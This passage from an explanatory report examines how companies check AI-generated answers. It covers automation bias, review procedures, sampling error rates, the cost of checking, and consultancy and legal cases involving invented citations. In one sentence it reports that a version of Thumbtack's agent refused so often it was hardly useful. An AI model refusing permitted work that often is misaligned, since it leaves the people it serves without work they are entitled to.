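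Her argument is weaker when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A contracts manager can open the amendment and read the fee, whereas a factory operator may have seconds to react. In the debt-collection trial, accuracy improved most on requirements that involved searching many pages for a specific fact. The assistant had already found and quoted that fact.

### Missed errors and harmful overrides

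Researchers have found automation bias in many fields. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews this evidence and reports that training and explicit instructions to verify the output did not eliminate the bias. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

People also reject good advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on decisions such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, the person switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers. People may defer to AI less once they have an answer of their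 own, though the studies also used different tasks and systems.

Such resistance can make decisions worse. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect lies with advice from a model that was right 90% of the time. They were right 76% of the time, so their overrides added about 14 mistakes per 100 cases. Green reports that US judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, typically with harmful results. But *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, possibly because they made better use of information it did not have. A company could look for such reviewers by checking how often their past overrides were right.

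Review becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as systems improve. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the system was wrong 20% of the time. The selective user, who rejected 75% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, did better than someone who accepted everything. If the system were wrong only 2% of the time, a reviewer with the same rates would correct 1.5 answers in every 100 and spoil 9.8. To improve on that system's accuracy while still correcting 75% of its errors, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about 1.5% of its right answers.

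When an AI system is more accurate than its reviewers, a company should therefore not expect their approval to make decisions more accurate. Letting them overrule the system whenever they disagree will probably make decisions worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the research, reaches a similar conclusion for decisions that can be scored as right or wrong, unless the collaboration is deliberately designed to prevent this. A sensible rule would let reviewers overrule the system only when they can identify something specific it missed or misread, such as the fee in the Harlow amendment.

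Most of the experiments gave people little chance to improve as reviewers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 result. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better when participants learned whether their decisions had been right, but the evidence is tentative. A company has little reason to expect reviewers to improve if it never tells them how their overrides turned out.

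Average accuracy can also hide rare but enormous errors. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write 20 programs to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets, a task from a 2016 statistics competition. Three programs did not run, and most of the others did worse than the human experts' entries. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where an effect of 0.8 counts as large. Anyone who looked at those two results would have rejected them. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer can still catch absurd answers without being able to improve ordinary ones, and so can a program that rejects impossible values.

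### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Green is mainly concerned with what happens when lawmakers assume that human review works. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machine, some stress that officials may disagree with the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. He argues that these policies make flawed systems appear safe, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person with the final say.

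The policies also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the responsibility lay mainly with those who chose and supplied the system. He argues that if a system is so unreliable that it needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

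Much of Green's evidence comes from policing and criminal justice, and from algorithms that predate current language models. The debt-collection trial shows that human review can work when reviewers have training, time and quotations to check. The trial also supports his point that having a reviewer guarantees little. In a sample of 92 real requests for judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough for rejection, but the Los Angeles court had rejected none for failing any of the seven requirements. The court's staff had no AI to defer to, but only about four minutes per case.

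A business can make the mistake Green describes by buying an unreliable system and requiring an analyst to approve every figure. The requirement may reassure the board even if the analyst has neither the time to check the figures nor the authority to reject the system.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One proposed remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own answer first, so that the AI's answer can't influence it. Green cites experiments in which this helped. In Everett and colleagues' trial, however, clinicians scored 82% when they gave their diagnosis first and 85% when they saw the AI's first, a difference that could be due to chance.

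Berger and colleagues propose going further. A person and the AI decide separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides between them. In a yes-or-no decision, the final answer then differs from the AI's only if two people independently disagree with it. If p is the AI's accuracy and h is each person's, and their errors are unrelated, the procedure beats the AI alone when

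(1 − p) × h² > p × (1 − h)²

If an AI's answer is overruled only when two reviewers both disagree with it, review improves the final decision when they correctly overrule the AI more often than they wrongly do so. Two people who judge independently and are each right 75% of the time would improve on any AI that is right less than 90% of the time.

People and AI often find the same cases difficult. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. The procedure was still 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues calculated this by recombining decisions from earlier experiments, so nobody in their study actually used the procedure.

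On average, the person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those. People who received the AI's advice ended up with the right answer in about 18 of the 34. The second person was right in about 21, which suggests that a company would do just as well by always siding with the AI. The procedure did better than the AI alone in some of the ten datasets, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

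For many business questions, deciding first would also remove the reason for using AI, since a manager would have to calculate North's revenue themselves. Writing down a plausible range first would take less work, though these studies did not test it. A manager who expected between 180,000 and 220,000 would have reason to question a figure of 250,000.

### Can another AI system do the checking?

AI checkers don't get tired, and some detect errors very well. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations that were supposed to meet several criteria. Half of the recommendations broke one criterion, and the material for each of these included a customer review that revealed the error. The models caught at least 99% of the errors.

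Some models also rejected many correct recommendations. The worst wrongly rejected 58% of them when it saw no account of how the answer had been produced, and 96% with a detailed account. The added detail barely affected the two most advanced models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a checker that catches all 20 errors but wrongly rejects 58% of the correct ones raises 66 warnings, 46 of them false, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described greatly reduced the false alarms.

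Checkers miss more errors when they haven't been given the relevant evidence. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak had created the seven errors they all missed by deleting information. This is worrying for business answers, where the missing item may be a side letter or a phone call. Litvak did not measure false alarms. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models often failed to spot the flaw and favoured specific, detailed descriptions even when the detail contained it.

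A checker is most useful if it doesn't share the blind spots of the system it checks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less variety than a person would. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies gave safer medical advice than models from one company reviewing their own work, which suggests that different companies' models make partly different mistakes. The final reviewer also had to be a strong model.

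These studies do not show how often a checker misses the errors that another system makes in ordinary business work. Planted errors may be a poor guide, because a mistake that one model makes naturally may look plausible to another. A company can measure how often its checker misses errors by testing it on a mix of past mistakes and correct answers from the company's own system.

### Declining to answer and reviewing doubtful cases

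A system can also avoid errors by withholding low-confidence answers. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and the system withholds the 20 with the lowest confidence. If 12 of those are wrong, 8 of the remaining 80 are wrong, and the error rate falls from 20% to 10%. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, about 4 of the withheld answers are wrong, and the error rate stays at about 20%.

*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which medical text systems became more reliable when they declined uncertain cases. AgentOnto, which enforces a company's definitions, also declined or asked for clarification when it could not safely give a result. But one version of Thumbtack's agent refused so often that it was hardly useful. Declining uncertain cases also doesn't prevent confident mistakes. For example, a system that lacks the rule on cancelled orders has no basis for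 flagging its figure for North as uncertain.

The system can send doubtful answers to a person instead of withholding them. If the reviewer corrects 75% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, reviewing all 100 answers produces 87 right ones. Reviewing only the 20 doubtful answers takes a fifth of the work and produces about 88, because the reviewer has fewer right answers to spoil. However, the eight wrong answers not flagged as doubtful remain uncorrected.

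*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tested asking people about only some parts of a decision. The task was to predict reviewers' overall scores from judgements on ten aspects. With AI judgements on all ten and human judgements on only two or three, the predictions were nearly as accurate as with a full human review. Asking people about the aspects on which they were most likely to disagree with the AI worked less well than asking about those the researchers' method selected. For the Harlow decision, this suggests asking the manager about the points that could change the outcome, such as the warehouse, and not about every disagreement over wording.

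MIT Sloan describes research by Choi and Xie on accounting software that gives a confidence level for each recommendation. More experienced accountants gained more from the software, and the researchers think these accountants may be more likely to step in when the confidence level is low.

### Reasons other than accuracy

A company may have good reason to keep a person in charge even if the person makes decisions less accurate. Someone has to choose the goal against which accuracy is measured. A system might be better than any manager at predicting what leaving Harlow would cost and how many deliveries would be late, but the owners would still be entitled to decide how much disruption to accept for lower prices. Even if the system could predict their choice, they might reasonably want to make it themselves.

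This reason applies to choices about aims, not to every step that leads to them. Counting late deliveries, for example, doesn't require personal judgement. If the manager uses the right to set priorities to justify replacing a correct count with a guess, the company gets a less accurate count.

One argument for human review is accountability, since a person can be questioned, disciplined or required to put things right, and an AI system cannot. Berger and colleagues give this as a reason why people must stay involved even where AI performs better. Bainbridge expected people to remain part of automated systems partly because the public would not accept dangerous systems without human involvement. Whatever the law requires, a customer who loses credit or a supplier who loses a contract may reasonably want a named person to answer for the decision.

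Green's objection limits this argument. Blaming an analyst who has four minutes per case and cannot change the system is convenient, but it does little to prevent the next mistake. The accountable person needs enough time, information and authority to affect the outcome. That person may be the executive who chose the system and decided where to use it, just as a finance director answers for the accounts without adding up every invoice.

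Accountability can also reduce accuracy if it requires a person to make each decision. In the lie-detection experiment, letting people decide raised the number of mistakes from 10 to 24 per 100 cases. A company might accept some loss of accuracy when it dismisses an employee, because the employee deserves a hearing from another person. The same loss would be harder to justify when the company matches invoices to payments.

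Dividing the work can reduce the conflict between accuracy and human control. The system could count Harlow's late deliveries and find the exit fee, while the manager decides what the warehouse is worth. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The studies they analyzed may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

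## How much checking is enough?

A company has limited time to check AI-generated answers, so it has to decide which ones to check and how thoroughly.

### When does a check pay?

A check saves money only if the answer is wrong, the check finds the error, and the error would have been costly. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong, a check finds 60% of the errors, and each check costs 80 euros in staff time. Checking 100 answers would then find 3 of the 5 errors. If each of those 3 errors would have cost the company 20,000 euros, the checks save 60,000 euros, or 600 euros per answer, which is well above the 80 euros spent on each check. If each would have cost only 500 euros, the checks save 15 euros per answer, and the company loses money by checking.

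In general, a check pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the answer is wrong, d is the probability that the check finds an error if there is one, L is the loss the company avoids by finding it, and c is the cost of the check. With the figures above, the check is worth its cost if L exceeds 80 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6), or about 2,670 euros.

Nobody knows these numbers exactly, but rough guesses are often enough. If the error rate were 2% instead of 5%, checking the 20,000-euro answer would still save 240 euros on average. Checking the 500-euro answer would save money only if more than a quarter of such answers were wrong.

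The cost of a check should include false alarms. If the reviewer also rejects 2% of right answers, and each mistaken rejection costs 1,000 euros, that adds 19 euros to the cost of every check. The loss from a wrong answer should include the later answers that reuse it. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a chain in which each step builds on the one before. If 5% of steps introduce a new error and nobody checks, 64% of results are wrong after 20 steps. If a check at each step catches 60% of the errors passed on from the previous one, the share of wrong results settles at about 8%.

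Anand and Singh also compare cheaper and more expensive checks. The more expensive check is worth choosing only if the extra errors it finds save more than its extra cost. Suppose a 200-euro check finds 90% of errors. If an error costs the company 20,000 euros, this check saves on average 300 euros more than the 80-euro check and costs only 120 euros more, so the company should use it. If an error costs 5,000 euros, it saves only 75 euros more, and the company should use the cheaper check. Their analysis is mathematical and includes no data from working systems.

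If a company cannot tell in advance which answers are riskier, the rule implies that it should check either all of them or none. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who advised manufacturers, proposed a tipping point of this kind in 1986, arguing that a factory should inspect either every incoming part or none (Baudin, 2017). Some people already apply a rough version of the rule to AI. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants described checking more when a mistake would have worse consequences, while 11% did not check at all.

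### When should the reviewer stop?

People usually find more errors in the first few minutes of checking than in the next few. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, who points out that people generally know when they have finished writing something. They find it harder to know when to stop checking, because they don't know whether any errors remain.

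In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) borrows a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/5). A reviewer therefore finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later work.

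Lijo works through a case in which a missed error takes ten hours to sort out and an error found in time takes ten minutes to fix. Checking is then not worthwhile if fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. By his formula, the reviewer should spend about 9 minutes on each draft if 5% contain an error, and about 12 minutes if 10% do. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. A more accurate system therefore saves the reviewer time, but it does not reduce errors in the finished work until fewer than 0.85% of its drafts contain one. This exact result depends on his formula for how people find errors, and Lijo found that it does not hold under other assumptions.

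Too much trust wastes more time than too little. In the same case, a reviewer who thinks a system errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per draft, but others then spend time dealing with the missed errors, for a net loss of 33 minutes. (This assumes that more than 8.5% of drafts contain an error.) A reviewer who thinks the system errs ten times as often as it does wastes only 7 minutes, so it is safer to guess high when the error rate is uncertain.

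Lijo tested how too much trust affects an AI reviewer that compared short briefs with companies' official filings. When the reviewer was told an error rate one-tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The reviewer was a single AI model with explicit instructions about costs, so people may behave differently.

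### Overreliance as a choice

The person who checks an answer may not be the one harmed by a missed error. An analyst who skips a check saves an hour of her own time, but another department may bear the loss months later.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. On this view, overreliance is often a choice, and a company can reduce it by making checks easier or more rewarding. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four possible ones. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time.

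Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted wrong exits less often with the highlighting, because following the highlighted route was much easier than solving the maze.

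Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right" and so on) did not help, even on the largest mazes. Following them took about as much effort as solving the maze. In a small additional test, the line changed colour where it went through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. A larger bonus for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, much as payment and feedback did in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

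In the last study, people could earn 100 credits and see only the AI's answer, or earn fewer credits and see its explanation too. They gave up about 17 more credits to see a highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. People therefore valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted.

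The mazes suited explanations unusually well because every wrong answer had a visible fault. A manager would see no such fault in the query that counted North's cancelled order as revenue. The idea that people choose not to check also fits some business errors poorly. A new employee who does not know the rule on cancelled orders has not decided that looking for them is too much work.

### Explanations that make checking easier

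Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps the person verify the answer. They contrast two highlighted texts. If a trusted encyclopedia says that Einstein was born in Ulm, reading that sentence is enough to confirm his birthplace. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't confirm that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

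Their survey of earlier research lists 29 comparisons. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations made answers verifiable. One of the explanations they classified as unhelpful for verification accompanied questions from the law-school admission test. Cohen and colleagues later found that ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students a great deal on questions from the same test. Whether an answer is verifiable may therefore depend on both the task and how well the explanation is written.

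Some explanations can confirm an answer but not refute it. A maze route that goes through a wall is wrong, but another route may lead to the same exit. Similarly, a failed citation is a reason to look further, but the claim may still be true.

To check a recommendation, the user may need evidence about the options the system rejected. Fok and Weld give the example of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. They expect that showing the route to one exit would help little, while showing the shortest route to each would help a lot. By the same reasoning, a system that recommends the cheapest haulage firm should show every firm's price.

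Fok and Weld also argue for judging a decision to rely on AI by what the person could have known beforehand, rather than by how the answer turned out. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time, relying on the system is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Similarly, a user who follows the cost rule will sometimes skip checking an answer that later proves wrong, but that decision may still have been a good one.

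### Four ways to check an answer

| Check | Usual effort | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cited passage | Seconds to minutes | Misread figures and citations that do not support the claim | Newer versions and documents the system never found |
| Recompute the figure | Minutes to hours | Arithmetic mistakes, wrong filters and wrong definitions | Mistakes in the data |
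| Consult an independent source | Minutes to days | Missing data, outdated documents and wrong assumptions | Mistakes that the source shares |
| Ask the same system again | Seconds | Mistakes that vary from one run to the next | Mistakes that the system repeats |

The manager could correct the exit fee by reading the amendment to Harlow's contract, but would not find the side letter that may cancel the fee. The manager would have to ask Harlow, or someone who negotiated the contract, to learn about that letter.

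Recomputing a figure works only if the person makes the important choices again, starting from the company's definition of revenue instead of rerunning the saved query. Even then, the total will be wrong if a clerk has entered a North order under "Nth", and only a source outside the order table, such as payments received, is likely to reveal the error. Anand and Singh warn that automated checks have the same weakness, because a check that runs on the same faulty tool as the answer becomes less reliable just when the company needs it.

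Independent evidence costs more even when software gathers it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on fact-checking false articles written by AI. The cheapest articles cost about 0.1 cents to write and more than 20 cents to check, and web searches accounted for about two thirds of checking costs on average. Simpler checks can cost far less. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), rule-based programs can check a reference for a fraction of a cent. A language model costs a few cents and raises enough false alarms that it is worth using mainly where errors are common or a person reviews its warnings.

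Asking the same question again takes almost no effort. A different answer shows that at least one of the two is wrong or that the question is ambiguous, but the user learns much less from a matching one. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions, repeating each one 15 times, and tested whether disagreement among the replies revealed which answers were wrong.

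The method ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 82% to 92% of the time when the errors varied between replies, but only 36% to 54% of the time, no better than guessing, when the model repeated the same error every time. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. The models tested were small or medium-sized and are now old, but the difficulty would apply to any system that lacks a fact, such as the rule on cancelled orders.

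Asking a different model is more informative than asking the same one again. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen 2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Two models that read the same incomplete company files would probably share more of their mistakes.

Several small checks may work better than one large one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) derives conditions under which a person with limited time can reach a set level of reliability by checking separate details but not by checking the whole claim at once. Each check must be easy enough to do well. More checks also bring more false alarms. If two independent checks each find 60% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of right answers, together they find 84% of errors but reject almost 10% of right answers.

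### Checking a sample

When a system answers the same kind of question thousands of times, a company can check a random sample to estimate the error rate, which is p in the cost rule. The calculation is simplest when the sample contains no errors.

If 5% of all answers were wrong, a randomly chosen answer would have a 0.95 chance of being right, and the chance that 59 were all right would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A company that finds no errors in 59 randomly chosen answers can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 5%. The 95% describes the method, which would produce an error-free sample less than one time in twenty if the true rate were 5% or more.

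| Error rate to rule out | Answers to check, all of them correct |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If every answer in a sample is correct, dividing 3 by the number of answers gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. A company that plans to allow for one error in its sample needs to check 93 answers, rather than 59, to support an error rate below 5%.

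In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate is below 0.85%. A company would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors before it could justify stopping.

### When a clean sample misleads

A system can have a low overall error rate and still get every question of one type wrong. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, and the only wrong ones are the 30 about customer rebates. The overall error rate is 3%, and a random sample of 59 has about a 16% chance of including none of the rebate answers. Even if the sample includes one, the company may treat it as an isolated mistake. Taking a separate sample for each type of question avoids this but requires more work. Choosing 59 answers from one afternoon is worse still, since they may all depend on the same table and be right or wrong together.

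The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer finds only 60% of them, 59 answers with no detected errors support an error rate below about 8%, not 5%. The company would need 99 such answers to support a rate below 5%. It can estimate what share of errors a reviewer misses by adding known mistakes to the sample, though real ones may be harder to spot.

A sample of checked answers shows only how accurate the system was when it gave them. A new model, a changed table or a new group of users can make the result out of date. For example, fifty-nine correct answers about domestic sales in March are weak evidence that the system will answer questions about export sales correctly in June.

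A sample of 59 is also too small to rule out rare catastrophic errors. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning they would have been harmful or dangerously wrong if someone had used them. If 5% of a system's answers are wrong and 3% of those are catastrophic, then 15 in 10,000 answers are catastrophic, and a sample of 59 has about a 92% chance of including none.

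The cost rule has a similar limit because it relies on averages. A company can absorb many small losses but may not survive one that exceeds its reserves, however unlikely. Checking an answer that could lead to such a loss, for example about whether the company can meet a loan payment, may be worth more than the formula suggests.

### How much time does checking take?

Recent surveys differ widely on how much time people spend checking and repairing AI output at work. Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI* estimates that each employee spends one and a half weeks a year fixing output, or a little over an hour a week, and that rework offsets 37% of the time AI saves. The survey covered more than 3,000 employees, half of them in leadership roles, according to Journal of Accountancy.

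ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* reports that a survey of 1,100 American users by the software company Zapier put the time spent fixing AI output at 4.5 hours a week. Finance and accounting teams spent 4.6 hours, and respondents most often named data analysis and charts as the work needing the most repair. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes another survey, in which 6,000 workers reported saving about 11 hours a week with AI but spending more than six checking, fixing and rerunning its work.

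Part of the difference probably comes from what each survey counted, since rerunning a failed request is not the same as checking a finished answer. All the figures are people's own estimates, and the companies behind the surveys sell AI products, including Glean, which sponsors the institute that produced the third. None of the figures measures how many errors the work uncovered, so a high one could mean that the output was poor or that people were careful.

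Averages also hide people who do no checking. In a Use.AI survey of 8,316 users, reported in TechRadar's *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*, 34% passed work on without checking it, 39% said checking had taken longer than doing the work themselves would have, and 58% had no rules about checking.

*GDPval* gives more detailed measurements. Professionals estimated that 220 tasks took them 404 minutes each on average, while experts took 109 minutes to review an AI system's version. The review cost about $86 in wages, compared with $361 for doing the task. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as a person, but experts preferred its version to the person's only 39% of the time, and OpenAI assumed that a person would redo the rest from scratch. With review and redoing included, work with GPT-5 was only 1.12 times as fast as work without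 AI, and work with the weaker GPT-4o was slower than work without AI.

The assumption about redoing work is harsh, because many of the rejected versions were usable or needed only small changes. The review times came from experts grading the work for a test, so an ordinary manager might be quicker. GPT-5 is also an old model, and work from newer models would need less redoing.

Better models do not remove review time, however. Lijo calculates that if people still spent 109 minutes reviewing each piece of work, even a model that never made a mistake would make these tasks only 3.6 times as fast. If clearer sources and calculations cut the review to 30 minutes, such a model could make them almost 12 times as fast.

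## Who is responsible when the answer is wrong?

When a wrong answer causes harm, the person blamed may not be the one who could have prevented it. An analyst may have approved the figure, but her employer decided how long she had to check it, and a supplier built the system that produced it. Consultancies and law firms have published enough errors since 2025 to show how responsibility is divided in practice. Most of these firms had rules on checking AI output, but outsiders still found mistakes in what they published.

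### Deloitte in Australia and Canada

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review an automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited sources that did not exist, according to Mint's *Deloitte's AI blunder in Australia should caution early adopters of this tech*. The department released letters and emails that include a journalist's list of the errors, among them two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte's report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

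Deloitte told the government that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Its quality control missed them. Staff also did not follow Deloitte's policy on telling clients about AI use. The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code. A senior official complained that when Deloitte apologised for the faulty citations, it did not tell the department that AI was the cause.

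The department demanded the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back from Deloitte. CFO Dive reports that the department confirmed a refund of more than A$97,000 on a contract of about A$440,000, so Deloitte paid back a little over a fifth of its fee. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* incorrectly gives the refund as A$440,000, the value of the whole contract. The $290,000 in the headline of Paoli's *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025) is the contract's value in US dollars.

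Deloitte corrected the report and stated that the changes did not affect its findings. That may be true, since a finding about a computer system can rest on the system's code. In that case, the sources that turned out not to exist were never the basis for the findings. Readers who took the footnotes as evidence were misled, even if every recommendation was sound.

The second case came to light in November 2025, when The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* revealed false citations in a staffing plan that Deloitte had written for the health department of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, for C$1.6 million. According to Fortune (2025), the 526-page report drew on made-up papers for its cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with work they had not done. The province had published the report in May, so neither it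 nor Deloitte had caught the errors in about six months.

Deloitte stood by its recommendations and called itself "fully responsible for the quality of our work" (The Independent, *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*). The province also stood by the plan, telling Brake (2026, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*) that the plan's lasting value was a forecasting model that the false citations did not affect. The province also changed its rules on disclosing AI use in public contracts.

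### Four consultancies in 2026

In the next four cases, firms had published the reports to attract business, so no client had paid for them. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, found all four. It has a commercial interest in finding many such cases, so it matters who else confirmed its results.

| Publisher | GPTZero's count | Confirmation | What the firm did |
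|---|---|---|---|
| EY Canada | 16 of 27 references invented | EY did not publicly dispute the findings | Withdrew the report and began a review |
| KPMG International | 5 of 45 citations correctly matched a source | The *Financial Times* verified errors, and four organisations disputed claims about themselves | Removed the report from websites and began an investigation |
| PwC Middle East | 4 invented citations in four reports, and many others that did not support the claims | The *Financial Times* verified the findings | Said it was updating "a limited number" of citations |
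| Accenture, with IE University | 15 of 89 sources invented or combined from several real ones | Accenture accepted that there were errors but denied that AI had caused them | Promised to correct and reissue the report |

In GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, 28 of the other 40 KPMG sources have a wrong title, author or date but point to something real, and 12 are too vague to identify, so the KPMG figure does not mean that KPMG invented them. GPTZero also compared the 33 citations it could identify with the claims they accompanied. It labelled 12 as supporting the claim, 7 as partly supporting it and 14 as not supporting it. One source, cited for a Dutch telecoms company's use of AI agents, used "agents" to mean human employees.

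The best evidence against KPMG's claims came from the organisations they described. KPMG had written that the Swiss bank UBS used AI agents in investment advice and compliance. UBS called this "factually incorrect", according to Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, which carries the *Financial Times* article. Swiss Federal Railways called a claim about its travel planning "not accurate", and Transport for London called another "misleading". A spokesperson for NHS Greater Manchester said KPMG's claim did not really match the press release it seemed to come from, which was about a lung cancer tool.

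PwC's reports cited few invented sources but many real ones that did not contain the claims attributed to them. PwC's own researchers, Onweller and colleagues, found the same pattern in AI-written reports. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero's investigation of PwC, gives the example of a claim that China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars. The cited source gives 3.58 million, and GPTZero thinks 13 million was the number of cars sold. The Irish Times reports that PwC did not explain how the errors got into its work.

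A reader could have caught one of the mistakes in EY's report without opening any source. According to AB magazine, from the accountancy body ACCA, the summary valued all loyalty points worldwide at more than US$200 billion and estimated that customers had left 30% to 50% of them unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at more than US$200 billion. The report credited two partners and a senior manager, as Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* notes, but naming them did not ensure that anyone had compared the two figures.

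Accenture blamed human error, which the evidence does not rule out. According to Dagens PS's *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, GPTZero itself accepts that its analysis does not prove AI wrote the text. Three of the rejected references led only to organisations' home pages, a mistake a hurried person could make. The cause makes no difference to someone relying on the report, but it matters to Accenture because an AI tool that invents sources and an employee who pastes the wrong link call for different remedies.

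Dagens PS also notes that an outsider found the errors in every case it lists, and that such a list cannot show how many errors firms catch before publication. The cases therefore do not show how often review fails, but they do show that the mistakes can stay public for months when it does. By the time KPMG withdrew its report, trade publications had repeated its claims and chatbots were citing it. An AI-generated answer that cites KPMG for UBS's use of agents would pass the tests for existence and citation support and still be false.

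### Lawyers must verify what they file

Professional duties are clearest in court. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline in New York, and his lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find them. One of the passenger's lawyers had relied on ChatGPT's answer that a case was real, and another had signed the brief without reading the cases. The judge saw nothing improper in using AI for help but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. He imposed a US$5,000 penalty, largely because the lawyers kept defending the invented cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

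Three years later, a far larger firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, made a similar mistake. In April 2026, it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case with invented and misquoted authorities. The firm had told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Wilbur (2026) in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, and its manual required them to check every AI-generated citation independently. The lawyers did not follow the rule, and a second review also missed the errors (Insurance Journal, 2026). Boies Schiller Flexner, an opposing firm, found them. The Sullivan & Cromwell partner in charge apologised to the judge, took personal responsibility and filed a corrected motion.

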